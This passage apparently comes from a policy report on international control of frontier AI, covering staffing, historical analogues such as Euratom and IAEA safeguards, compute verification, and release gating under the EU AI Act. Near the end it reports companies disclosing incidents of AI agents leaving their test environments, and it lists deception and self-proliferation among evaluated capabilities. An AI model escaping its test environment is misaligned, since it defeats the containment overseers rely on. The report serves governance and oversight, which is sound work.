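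A threshold that rose with the frontier would keep the caseload small. In the median scenario, only 11 models a year would use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute by 2030, so about 40 staff would be enough. A rising threshold would not help a treaty that has to lower its threshold over time.

The European Union, which supervises models but does not license training runs, has the nearest comparable staff. The unit that evaluates frontier models had 36 people in July 2026, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A Commission reply quoted in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* puts the number slightly above 40, out of more than 140 in the whole AI Office. The Commission was adding 38 people as enforcement began, according to AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*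 (2026). Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the safety unit and the unit for regulation and compliance together employ 71 people, and that about 40 more posts are expected in 2027. A study by the organisation Pour Demain, reported in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

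An international body could probably afford 255 people, but might struggle to hire them. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* contrasts the office's €46.5 million with the £100 million Britain's institute started with. Britain also freed its institute from much of the civil-service bureaucracy, and at least two people left Brussels to work there. An international secretariat would compete for staff with both, and with the companies it regulated, and its members would argue over how many posts each nationality should get.

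### International ownership of nuclear production

In March 1946, the Acheson–Lilienthal report, written by advisers to the US government, proposed placing the dangerous parts of the nuclear industry under international ownership. An Atomic Development Authority would control uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. It would license safer activities, such as small research reactors, to governments and companies.

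The advisers doubted that inspectors could police plants run by individual states, because the same plant could serve a power or weapons programme. If the Authority alone could run such plants, any national plant would be a violation, and inspectors would not need to guess anyone's intentions. The Authority would also spread its plants among countries, so that no state could gain a decisive advantage by seizing those on its territory.

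Bernard Baruch, the financier who presented the American plan to the UN that June, added a provision that violators would be punished and that no member of the Security Council could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted bombs banned and existing ones destroyed first, and refused to give up its veto or let an international body own its nuclear industry. At the end of December, the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Without Soviet consent, the plan went no further, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949.

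The Authority never existed, so nobody knows whether international ownership would have worked. The dispute over which steps should come first is more instructive. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to forgo the bomb while the United States still had several, and the Soviet plan would have required the United States to disarm before it could inspect any other country. An AI body would raise a similar problem if it let American companies keep their strongest models while refusing licences for Chinese models of the same size.

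### The Euratom Supply Agency

The Euratom Treaty, which six European countries signed in 1957, gives its Supply Agency the first right to buy nuclear ores and fuels produced in member states. Only the agency may conclude supply contracts, including those for imports. The Community owns the plutonium and enriched uranium in civilian use, but the treaty gives lawful holders an unlimited right to use and consume them, so Community ownership makes little practical difference to a power company.

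The negotiators had expected uranium to be scarce, but it soon became plentiful, and the agency let buyers and sellers negotiate their own contracts and send them in for signature. Under its rules, the agency normally has ten working days to decide. It has used its power mainly to keep buyers from depending too much on one supplier. In the 1990s, it approved a German utility's contract only on condition that the uranium did not come from the former Soviet Union, and the European courts upheld the decision.

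France acted in the 1960s as though the supply rules had lapsed, until the European Court of Justice ruled against it in 1971. The system survived because its members already had a common court and wider reasons to cooperate, and because the agency rarely denied anyone fuel. The treaty also leaves material intended for defence outside Community ownership, so France did not have to choose between Euratom and its nuclear weapons. The agency manages with around 20 staff, but it examines contracts for a familiar product. An AI body could copy the agency's short deadline only for runs that raised no new questions.

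### Annual limits on narcotic drugs

Under a system that dates from 1931, each government estimates every year how much of each narcotic drug its doctors and researchers will need. The International Narcotics Control Board, whose 13 members serve as individual experts, reviews and confirms the figures. If the Board and a government disagree, the Board can publish its own estimate. It also sets estimates for countries that submit none, including those outside the treaty.

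A country must keep its manufacture and imports within limits based on its estimate. If too much of a drug goes to one country, the Board notifies the treaty's parties, and they must stop exporting that drug there for the rest of the year, except when patients urgently need it. A government that has underestimated its needs can submit a supplementary estimate with its reasons.

Little of the legal international trade is now diverted to traffickers, partly because each shipment needs permits from both the importing and the exporting country. Governments also gain almost nothing by importing more morphine than their hospitals can use. But the limits do not restrict the illegal poppy fields and secret laboratories that supply the heroin market. They also did not prevent the United States from raising its estimates while American doctors overprescribed oxycodone. The Board can check the arithmetic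 in an estimate, but it has much less basis for telling a government that its patients need fewer painkillers.

National estimates would restrain AI developers even less. Every government with a large AI industry would have a reason to claim a high need for training compute, and there is no equivalent of a hospital's consumption records to check the claim against.

### Research on live smallpox virus

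The WHO declared smallpox eradicated in 1980. Only two laboratories may now hold the live virus, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Russian institute VECTOR near Novosibirsk. A WHO committee reviews each proposed research project and asks whether it needs live virus. WHO teams also inspect both sites. The arrangement rests on World Health Assembly resolutions, which are recommendations, and the WHO could not confiscate either stock.

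The committee has approved work on diagnostic tests, vaccines and drugs, including research that helped the antiviral tecovirimat win American approval in 2018. Approving projects has proved much easier than ending them. An expert committee recommended destroying the stocks at the end of 1993, but the assembly has repeatedly postponed doing so.

Control over smallpox research has held mainly because there are only two sites, few scientists want to do the work, and the live virus has almost no commercial value. Both governments also want to keep their stocks, so they give up little by complying. But in 2014, staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a government laboratory in Bethesda, Maryland. A Canadian team then rebuilt horsepox, a related virus, from about $100,000 of mail-order DNA and published the work in 2018. The committee had no authority over horsepox, and the experiment suggested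 that a skilled team might make smallpox without access to either stock. More efficient training methods could weaken control over AI chips in the same way.

### Which conditions hold for AI chips

| Case | Few sites | Scarce physical input | Trust among members | Low commercial value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan | Yes, in 1946 | Yes, or so negotiators thought | No | Yes at the time, but huge military value | Rejected |
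| Euratom | Moderately few | Only at first | Yes | No | Lasted with light use |
| Narcotics estimates | Few legal manufacturers | Legal supply only | Little needed | No | Contained the legal trade |
| Smallpox research | Two | Yes, until DNA synthesis improved | Enough | Yes | Mostly held |
| AI training | Few for the largest runs | Yes, but growing fast | Not between the United States and China | No | Untested |

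None of the four conditions is present in every arrangement that lasted. Euratom and the narcotics system both deal with valuable goods, and the narcotics system includes governments that distrust each other. But in all three arrangements that lasted, states gave up little by obeying the rules. The Baruch Plan would have required them to give up much more, and it failed even though there were few sites to control and the input looked scarce.

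AI chips come closest to meeting the conditions of few sites and a scarce input. Belfield compares them with the specialised equipment on the export-control lists of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Each of those goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the chip supply chain have only one to three. But chips are becoming less scarce. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. Chips also last for years, unlike power-plant fuel or morphine, which are used up, so a company can buy chips for ordinary commercial work and later use them for an illegal training run.

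Some allies trust each other and could copy much of Euratom's system, but the two countries with the leading developers do not trust each other. The hardest condition to meet is low commercial value. While refusing a smallpox project disappoints a few scientists, refusing a training run could cost a company billions of dollars and, in its government's view, deprive the country of a military advantage.

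### Licence, quota or ban

States could choose a national quota instead of a licence or a flat ban. Each state would receive a yearly allowance of training compute and divide it among its developers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) also proposes limits on chip production, which would work like a quota at an earlier stage and be hard to reverse quickly.

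The choice between approving runs individually and banning them all depends on how much harm a dangerous run could do and how well the body can recognise one in advance. Suppose developers plan 20 runs in a year, one of them dangerous. Losing a safe run counts as 1 unit of harm, and letting the dangerous run proceed counts as *D* units. A body that catches 80% of dangerous runs and wrongly refuses 10% of safe ones has an expected harm of 0.2*D* + 1.9. A ban has a harm of 19, because it stops all the safe runs. The ban is therefore better only if *D* is more than about 86. If the body catches only half of dangerous runs, the ban is better once *D* is more than about 34.

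A quota that halved the number of runs without regard to danger would result in a loss of 0.5*D* + 9.5, halfway between the losses under a ban and under no rule, so it could never beat the better of the two. In practice, states would give up their least valuable runs first, which would reduce the loss, but the dangerous run might not be among them. The main attraction of a quota is that no foreign official needs to examine a company's plans.

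| | Cost of errors | Speed | Room for favouritism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Low if the body can recognise danger, high if it cannot | Weeks or months per run | Large, through delays, conditions and refusals |
| National quota | Dangerous runs can proceed if they fit within the total | One negotiation a year, then national decisions | Large when states divide the total, and again when each government divides its share |
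| Flat ban | Loses every safe run above the threshold | Immediate, but slow to relax | Small unless the treaty allows exceptions |

Favouritism in licensing can be hard to prove, because a body can delay one company's application by asking for more information without ever refusing it. Published deadlines, written reasons and a record of each applicant's waiting time would make this easier to detect. Under a quota system, unfairness would be visible from the start. Shares based on past training compute would give the United States most of the total, while shares based on population would give India far more than its developers could use. India could sell the surplus, which would give it a reason to join, but the largest buyers would probably be American and Chinese companies.

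## Checking what is being trained

Licences, quotas and bans all depend on facts that developers and their governments may want to keep secret. The body has to know how many advanced chips exist and where they are, check that declared sites do the work their operators declare, and have good reason to believe that nobody is running a large undeclared site. *How to Catch a GPU* sorts the checks in eight proposals by these tasks and finds that most concern chips already under supervision. Hidden sites get less attention, although searching for them is the first task to become unmanageable as the compute needed for a violation falls.

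In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rated 20 mechanisms by how close they are to use. A mechanism counts as deployable if working systems exist, near-term if it needs engineering but no basic research, and in need of research if nobody has a working prototype. The rest are speculative. The ratings are one engineer's judgements from published work, and chip makers or intelligence agencies may be further ahead. The table groups the main mechanisms by method. The paper does not rate site declarations separately.

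| Method | What it can show | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry | Who owns which chips | Companies' buying plans and a country's total computing power | Near-term |
| Site declarations | What an operator claims to have and do | Locations of sites and planned training runs | Need a legal duty, but no new technology |
| Power and network monitoring | How busy a site is, and often whether it is training a model | Level and timing of activity | Deployable for a rough picture, near-term for singling out AI work |
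| On-site inspection | Whether the equipment matches the declaration | Layout, custom hardware and security arrangements | Deployable |
| Re-running declared work | Whether a training run happened as described | Weights, data and methods, unless a neutral facility does the work | Needs research |
| Mechanisms built into chips | How much work a chip has done, and of what kind | Little, if the design works | Need research, except for simple location checks |

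### Counting and locating chips

A registry would give every advanced chip an ID at the factory and record each sale, move and disposal. This is practical for new chips because few companies make them. TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced logic in AI chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, so a fairly small team could follow production from the start.

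Chips already in use are harder to locate. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI, working from public sources, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the others to China and the rest to a mix of smaller companies and unknown owners. It had identified the buildings housing only 15% of all the chips, though it was looking only for large sites. Investigators could probably trace many more, according to the paper, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That many H100s could still finish a 10²⁷ FLOP training run in about a month, though one owner is very unlikely to have them all. Governments with access to sales records could trace more of the chips, and Scher and colleagues also propose mandatory reporting and intelligence work.

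The registry records where a chip should be, and a timing check can test whether it is there. A server at a known place sends the chip a coded request and measures how long the reply takes. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes two milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 300 kilometres away. The taxonomy cites an estimate that the checks would need several dozen servers and cost less than $1 million over several years.

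Site declarations would list each data centre's chips, power supply and large training runs. A declaration alone would not prove compliance, but it would give inspectors specific claims to test. Cloud companies already record chip types, hours of use and network traffic to bill their customers. A treaty would have to require companies that run their own data centres to keep the same records. Governments may object more to disclosing locations than to the paperwork, because a state threatening sabotage, as Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe, could use the list to choose targets.

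### Watching declared sites

Electricity use is among the least intrusive evidence about a site, because operators and utilities already measure it. A large training run draws high, steady power for weeks, but a climate simulation can too. The taxonomy found no published study of how often power readings would cause false alarms. Data on network traffic and on how hard the chips are working help distinguish training from simulation. Software with access to such data identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs. But the data came from cooperative computing centres, so accuracy could be much lower in a rival state.

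Inspectors can count chips, compare them with the registry, examine how they are connected, and install cameras and seals. Inspections need many trained people, and a visit shows only the situation on that day unless inspectors stay or leave instruments behind. If serious doubt remains, the operator can switch the chips off and inspectors can confirm that they stay off. *How to Catch a GPU* treats this as a last resort that works even where other monitoring fails. Switching the chips off also reveals almost nothing about their owner's work, but the owner loses all use of them.

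An inspector can test a developer's account of a training run by re-running parts of it. The developer regularly saves the model's weights and records which data it used at each stage. The inspector picks some stages at random, repeats them from the saved weights and compares the results. Suppose a run has 1,000 stages and the developer has misreported 5% of them. If the inspector repeats 50, the chance of finding at least one false stage is 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92%, and the check uses 5% of the original compute. The comparison has to allow for small numerical differences between machines, and researchers haven't yet proved that such protocols are secure.

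The saved weights are the developer's most valuable secret, so few companies would hand them to foreign officials. One alternative is to repeat the work on a neutral cluster that both sides trust. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes another, in which inspectors record a timestamped hash of all traffic into and out of the data centre. A hash is a short code calculated from data. In practice, nobody can recover the data from the code or find different data with the same code, so the inspectors cannot use the hash to read the traffic. If they later have questions, the operator has to show that its declared work accounts for the recorded traffic. The method can show that a cluster did no undeclared work, but inspectors need other checks to establish whether the declared work was allowed.

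A treaty that restricted research as well as compute would require inspectors to look at content. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers software that scans users' requests and models' answers for forbidden research. Many companies already scan for other prohibited uses, so adding a category would be fairly easy, but proving to outside inspectors that the scanning covered everything would be much harder. Customers would also have to accept that an international body had an interest in what they asked.

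### Mechanisms built into chips

Inspectors could visit less often if chips measured their own work. Nvidia's H100 already counts operations, but Nvidia designed the counters for finding faults, and an owner could change the readings. Stronger designs put a separate security processor in a sealed enclosure to record the chip's work and confirm facts about a training run without disclosing the model. In other designs, the chip would slow down or stop unless its digital licence was renewed periodically. Al Ramiah and colleagues want chips that halt after a set number of operations, but concede that the hardware mechanisms are not ready.

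The taxonomy cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the new chip features, then another four years before enough chips in use have them. Work that began now would therefore take effect between 2032 and 2034. Governments could impose such designs while chipmaking remains concentrated, which the taxonomy predicts will last until sometime between 2032 and 2036. A regime that starts before enough chips have the features has to rely mainly on older methods. Physical inspection and rough power monitoring are among the few that the taxonomy rates as both ready now and a strong fit for verifying a multilateral treaty.

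The taxonomy recommends a standard for the chips closer to that of nuclear inspection, in which tampering need not be impossible but must leave evidence that an inspector can find. Remote shutdown raises a different political issue because it would give whoever controlled the licences power over other countries' computers.

### Searching for undeclared sites

Checks on how chips are used cannot find a secret data centre, because they cover only chips that inspectors already monitor. Satellites can search for one without the host government's permission. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts, and its cooling equipment is unusually large for the size of the building. In a test described in *How to Catch a GPU*, image-recognition software found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts but none of the few below it. Smaller sites look more like ordinary commercial buildings. The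 10,000-chip figure rests on this one analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find much smaller sites.

Even a large site can be hard to identify as an AI data centre. A 2023 study estimated that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide drew more than 10 megawatts, and that was probably an undercount. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills also draw high, steady power. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could be fully confident that a state was not hiding a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although one at the top of that range would be difficult to hide.

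An international body would depend partly on company records and on tips from national intelligence services and whistleblowers. It would need the right to follow up on this information by inspecting undeclared sites. The Chemical Weapons Convention provides for this through challenge inspections.

### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

Under the NPT, states without nuclear weapons agree to declare all their nuclear material to the IAEA. The agency then checks the declarations by material accounting, which is similar to a stocktake in a warehouse. For each part of a plant, over each period:

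*material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock*

Inspectors compare the operator's books with their own measurements. Seals and cameras cover the time between visits.

The agency judges any shortfall against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount of material that might be enough to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235. The agency also has goals for how quickly it should notice a loss. In a July 2025 letter to Iran, it gave its goal as one month for a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium (IAEA, 2025).

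The accounts never balance perfectly, because nobody can measure all the material in a working plant exactly. If a plant that reprocesses spent fuel handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the measurements are accurate to 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. At such plants the agency has to rely heavily on cameras, seals and frequent visits.

Iraq exposed a different weakness. Before the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors regularly visited its main nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha and found the declared material in place. After the war, inspectors with much wider powers from the Security Council discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha itself, in buildings outside the routine inspections. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) reports that Iraq had also hidden the programme's extent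 from the United States. Iraq went on concealing parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological weapons programme for years, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family dispute.

The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, which its board approved in 1997. States that accept it declare much more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of centrifuge parts, and nuclear research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, and take swabs that may reveal traces of undeclared enrichment. The protocol is voluntary, and by the end of June 2025 it was in force in 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements, according to the IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025).

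The agency also plans its inspections around the routes by which each state could obtain material for a bomb. Analysts estimate how long each route would take, partly with a model of an undeclared plant, and direct the most effort at routes that are short or involve the most sensitive material. An AI body could do the same. Misusing an existing data centre would be a much shorter route than building a secret chip factory, so inspectors should spend most of their time on data centres.

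In 2024, the IAEA carried out more than 3,000 field verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It reached conclusions about 175 of the 190 states where it applied safeguards, according to NEI Magazine's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. The agency's regular budget has recently been €400–450 million a year, with close to 40% for safeguards. The safeguards department employs roughly 900 people, about a third of them inspectors.

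An AI body that visited every data centre in the 2023 estimate as often as the IAEA visits its sites would make about 770 to 3,050 visits a year. The cost would be small compared with what companies spend on chips. Securing access is harder than securing funding. For example, the IAEA stopped all field verification in Iran in February 2026 (IAEA, 2026).

### Chips compared with fissile material

Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) draws on nuclear arms control because that field has over 50 years of international verification under more than a dozen agreements. The rest of post-war arms control has only two major agreements with international verification. Baker thinks that, with some preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying an AI treaty would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed.

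| Point | Fissile material | AI chips | Easier to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | Often powder or liquid, with measurement error | Separate items with serial numbers | Chips |
| Detection | Radiation and chemical traces | No distinctive emissions | Fissile material |
| Production | Few enrichment and reprocessing plants | Few advanced factories | Similar |
| Civilian use | Most reactor fuel needs further processing before use in a bomb | The same chips do permitted and forbidden work | Fissile material |
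| Amount that matters | Nearly constant | Falls as training methods improve | Fissile material |
| Ageing | Plutonium stays usable for thousands of years | Chips lose most of their value within years | Chips |
| Final product | A physical weapon | A file that people can copy | Fissile material |

The total computation in a training run depends on how many chips it uses and for how long. Since 10,000 H100s need about a month to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, a body enforcing a limit at that level would have to notice 10,000 missing chips within a month, or 1,000 within ten months. As training became more efficient, inspectors would need more accurate records of chips even if nobody bought more of them.

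Chips that inspectors overlook today will gradually fall behind newer ones, whereas overlooked plutonium remains dangerous for generations. This helps inspectors most if the registry covers all new chips, because the hidden stock cannot then grow.

The most awkward difference between nuclear and AI inspections is in verifying civilian use. An inspector can measure the enrichment of reactor fuel and confirm that it is far below weapons grade without learning much about the power station. But the chips in a data centre look the same whether they are being used to answer customers' questions or to train a forbidden model. To tell which, the inspector needs evidence about the computing work itself, which is what the owner most wants to protect.

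### What ten inspections are worth

If each inspection independently has a 20% chance of finding a violation, ten inspections have about an 89% chance of finding it (1 − 0.8¹⁰). A body with mediocre inspections could therefore still deter most violations by inspecting repeatedly.

Inspections are rarely independent, because whatever causes one to miss a violation often causes the next to miss it too. If inspectors have a 40% chance per visit of finding each violation in one half of the total, and no chance of finding those in the other half, one inspection finds 20% of all violations on average. Ten inspections find 0.5 × (1 − 0.6¹⁰), slightly less than 50%, and no number of inspections can find more than half. At Tuwaitha, more visits to the declared buildings would not have revealed the work in the buildings next to them.

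Using several methods helps only if they fail for different reasons. Satellite images, aerial photographs and power readings all become less useful as sites get smaller, so they tend to fail at the same sites. Sales records and tips from employees complement them better, though smaller sites also have fewer employees and leave less paperwork. At declared sites, inspectors can gain some independence by randomly choosing which stages of a training run to repeat. If they choose after the developer has committed to its records, the checks come close to meeting the formula's assumptions.

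More checks also produce more false alarms. If each check has a 2% chance of wrongly flagging an honest site, the chance that at least one of ten independent checks will flag it is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%. Out of 500 honest sites, about 90 would come under suspicion. The body would need a slower, more careful second stage before it accused a government.

### Inspection and secrecy

Coe and Vaynman argue that states rarely agree to limit their weapons mainly because inspectors would learn more than whether a state is complying. They think fear of cheating is an incomplete explanation, because a state could prove its honesty by giving inspectors enough access. But monitoring strong enough to reassure one side can expose the other's weaknesses, and the first side may then prefer to exploit them instead of keeping the agreement.

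In their model, one state might arm in secret and another monitors it. Monitoring has to detect cheating often enough to deter it, which sets a minimum level of openness. It also must not give the monitoring state an advantage so large that the monitoring state would break the agreement itself, which sets a maximum. No deal is possible if the minimum is above the maximum.

Without the model's discount for later gains, the minimum chance of detection *t* has to satisfy

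[*s* + *t*(1 − *s*)] × *R* ≥ *sG* − *c*

*s* is the chance that one round of secret work succeeds, *G* is the cheater's gain from success, *c* is the cost of the work, and *R* is the reward for keeping the agreement. The cheater loses the reward if the other side detects the work or if the work succeeds and becomes known. With *R* = 5, *G* = 20, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.1, the other side has to detect at least 22% of cheating to deter it. If *s* doubles to 0.2, the minimum rises to about 63%. If any monitoring able to detect more than half of cheating would expose too much, an agreement is possible when *s* is 0.1 but not when it is 0.2.

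In this model, a deal would always be possible if monitoring revealed only cheating, however strong the temptation to cheat. Better ways to protect secrets could therefore make an agreement possible where it had seemed impossible.

Coe and Vaynman find the trade-off in three historical settings:

- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed that the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but could not convince other governments of this, which contributed to the war of 2003.
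- Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might reveal its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them so that it could be sure Germany remained weaker. The powers did limit large warships, which spies could count without any inspections.
- During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered weapons that each side could monitor by itself.

These rivalries account for almost 40% of the world's arming over the past two centuries. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic hawks would have less to object to if governments could accept stronger inspections.

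Some features of AI worsen the trade-off between verification and secrecy, and others ease it. The trade-off is worst when the controlled item resembles civilian goods and is kept near other secrets. A data centre may hold model weights, new training methods and customers' data. The trade-off is milder when private firms own the sites and the press already reports on them, so a closed state such as China might give up more than the United States if both granted equal access, although American companies have the more valuable models to protect. Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their own agreement could leak sensitive information.

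The main reply is that inspectors can learn whether a state is complying without seeing much else. Nuclear arms control has examples. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors spent 13 years outside the gates of a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, checking what came out, while Soviet inspectors did the same in Utah. In the late 1990s, the United States, Russia and the IAEA developed instruments to confirm that a container held weapons plutonium without displaying the sensitive measurements, but the two governments never put the system into regular use.

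Recording hashes of a data centre's traffic applies inspection at the gate to AI. The inspectors stay outside the computing and see only the hashes, and the 2026 design is meant to avoid relying on a processor that both sides must trust. But the taxonomy warns that perfect privacy and perfect verification conflict, and most of the promising methods still need research. Hashes also don't hide a data centre's location or power use, so they do little to reassure a government that fears an attack on the site.

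*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that controls on superintelligence might face a milder trade-off than controls on AI in general, because most civilian AI work would look different from an attempt to build superintelligence and no economy yet depends on superintelligence. The argument is plausible for a limit near the top of the range, where a forbidden run would occupy an enormous cluster for weeks. It is much less plausible for MIRI's approval threshold of 10²² FLOP, which would bring inspectors into ordinary research clusters.

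## Deciding whether a model may be released

By the time a developer asks to release a model, the body can test it and no longer has to rely on forecasts. But the developer has already paid for the training run and may have used the model internally for months.

### From notification to recall

Belfield calls the last stage of his plan for domestic regulation "release gate regulation". Regulators would decide whether to authorise a potentially high-risk model after independent tests. An international body could proceed in the same order:

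1. Notification: the developer states which model it wants to release, to whom and in what form, and submits its own test results. It also submits a hash of the weights, so that the body can later confirm that the released model is the one it tested.
2. Access: evaluators receive the model with its safeguards, as customers would use it, and without them, as a thief or a skilled jailbreaker might. If they also have the weights, they can train the model a little further to see whether it has abilities that ordinary prompts do not bring out.
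3. Tests: evaluators look for dangerous capabilities and try to defeat the safeguards. Scholefield and colleagues list cyberattacks, deception, weapons acquisition, AI development and self-proliferation among the capabilities that evaluators might test.
4. Finding: evaluators report what the model can do, how confident they are, and what they could not test.
5. Decision: officials who answer to the member states approve the release, attach conditions or refuse. Someone other than the evaluators should do this, because how much risk to accept is not a technical question.
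6. Monitoring and recall: the developer reports serious incidents, and the body can restrict or withdraw the model if new evidence appears.

Under Belfield's plan, regulators who are not satisfied could ask for more tests, stronger safeguards or further training on different data. Each request leads to another round of testing, so the body would need to limit the number of rounds.

An approval also has to apply to a particular version. Developers change hosted models often, and a model that is harmless as a chatbot may be dangerous once it can run programs for hours without supervision. The body could list the changes that require a new application, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, and let developers make all other changes without applying.

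### Hosted services and published weights

If a company hosts a model, the body can order the company to cut off access. Anthropic did this for two models in June after the American export order. Most users lose access at once in such a recall, but thieves may already have copied the weights, competitors may have trained smaller models on the outputs, and a hospital that depends on the service may need time to replace it.

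Anyone who downloads a model's published weights can keep them and remove the model's safeguards through further training. Ordering the main download sites to remove the weights would slow the spread of new copies but would not affect existing ones. If researchers discover a year later that the model has a dangerous capability, everyone who kept a copy will have access to that capability.

The body should therefore require stronger evidence of safety before it lets a developer publish a model's weights than before it lets the developer host the model. Suppose a safe model provides 10 units of benefit a month for two years, or 240 in total, while a dangerous one does 2,000 units of harm a month. If the body withdraws a dangerous hosted model after one month, the harm totals 2,000 units. If the developer has published the weights, the harm continues for two years and totals 48,000. Approval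 is worthwhile if the chance of danger is below 240/2,240, or about 11%, for the hosted model, and below 240/48,240, or about 0.5%, for the published one. The same test results could justify letting a developer host a model but not publish it.

This advantage depends on noticing the harm quickly. If the body took a year to discover that a hosted model was dangerous, the acceptable chance would fall to about 1%.

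Staged release lets the body gather evidence from real use before it commits itself. A developer might first serve a few vetted customers, then the public, and publish the weights only after a long period without a serious incident. If *n* independent tasks produce no serious incident, the true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. A thousand customers who each run 100 tasks a day for 30 days produce 3 million tasks, so a trial without a serious incident would suggest a rate below one in a million. If the public then ran 50 million tasks a day, that rate would still allow up to 50 serious incidents a day.

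Vetted customers also differ from the public, because vetting is meant to exclude people who would misuse the model. A staged release therefore provides better evidence about accidents than about deliberate misuse.

### The European Commission's powers

The European Commission is the only supranational authority that can already order a frontier model off a market. The EU's AI Act lets the Commission enforce the rules for general-purpose models, and the Commission's AI Office handles most of the enforcement. Member states advise through a board but cannot veto a decision against a company.

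Article 51 of the Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk, meaning a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The provider (the company that places the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will, but can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk, sometimes after an alert from its scientific panel. The panel can issue an alert under Article 90 by simple majority, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

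Article 91 lets the Commission demand documents and other information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must state its purpose, set a deadline and warn of fines for incorrect or misleading answers. If the answers are not enough, Article 92 lets the Commission evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so.

Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, the Commission can ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while using it. It can also ask for all the access that the provider's employees have. It can make the provider switch off any logging that would record what the evaluators did, which helps keep the tests secret from the company. Few developers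 would willingly give an international inspectorate this much access, but they may have to give it to the Commission if they want to sell in Europe.

*Article 93* lets the European Commission request that a provider comply with its obligations, reduce a risk that an evaluation has revealed, or "restrict the making available on the market, withdraw or recall the model". Under Article 101, the Commission may fine a provider that does not comply with such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The percentage gives the higher limit for any company with turnover above €500 million, so a company with €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

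Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam, quoted in Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), expects corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. He thinks fines are a smaller risk for a company than having to stop using a system until it can prove compliance.

None of these articles requires a developer to get approval before release. A provider can notify the Commission and launch its model without waiting for a reply, and the Commission must then gather the evidence for any restriction. If approval were required, the developer would have to wait and persuade the regulator, and this difference matters most for models whose weights are published.

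The implementing act gives the Commission one power that comes close to a veto. If there is an urgent risk of serious harm to health, safety or another public interest protected by the Act, the Commission can order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings. But it first needs a provisional finding that the provider has broken the Act, and it has to learn of the danger before the launch.

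### What the Commission has done since August

The Commission's enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026. Its first formal requests for information went out on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because he is a lawyer who represents providers. One set of requests went to developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published adequate summaries of their training data.

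The Commission's tone hardened as companies disclosed more incidents of agents leaving their test environments. On 11 September, its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) that the Commission had not publicly raised a recall over specific incidents before. The Commission was also building its own secure test environments so it would not have to rely on developers' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

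On 9 October, the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel on loss of control. A few days later, *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported, citing Euronews, that OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents, but that the AI Office had found them insufficient and sent formal requests.

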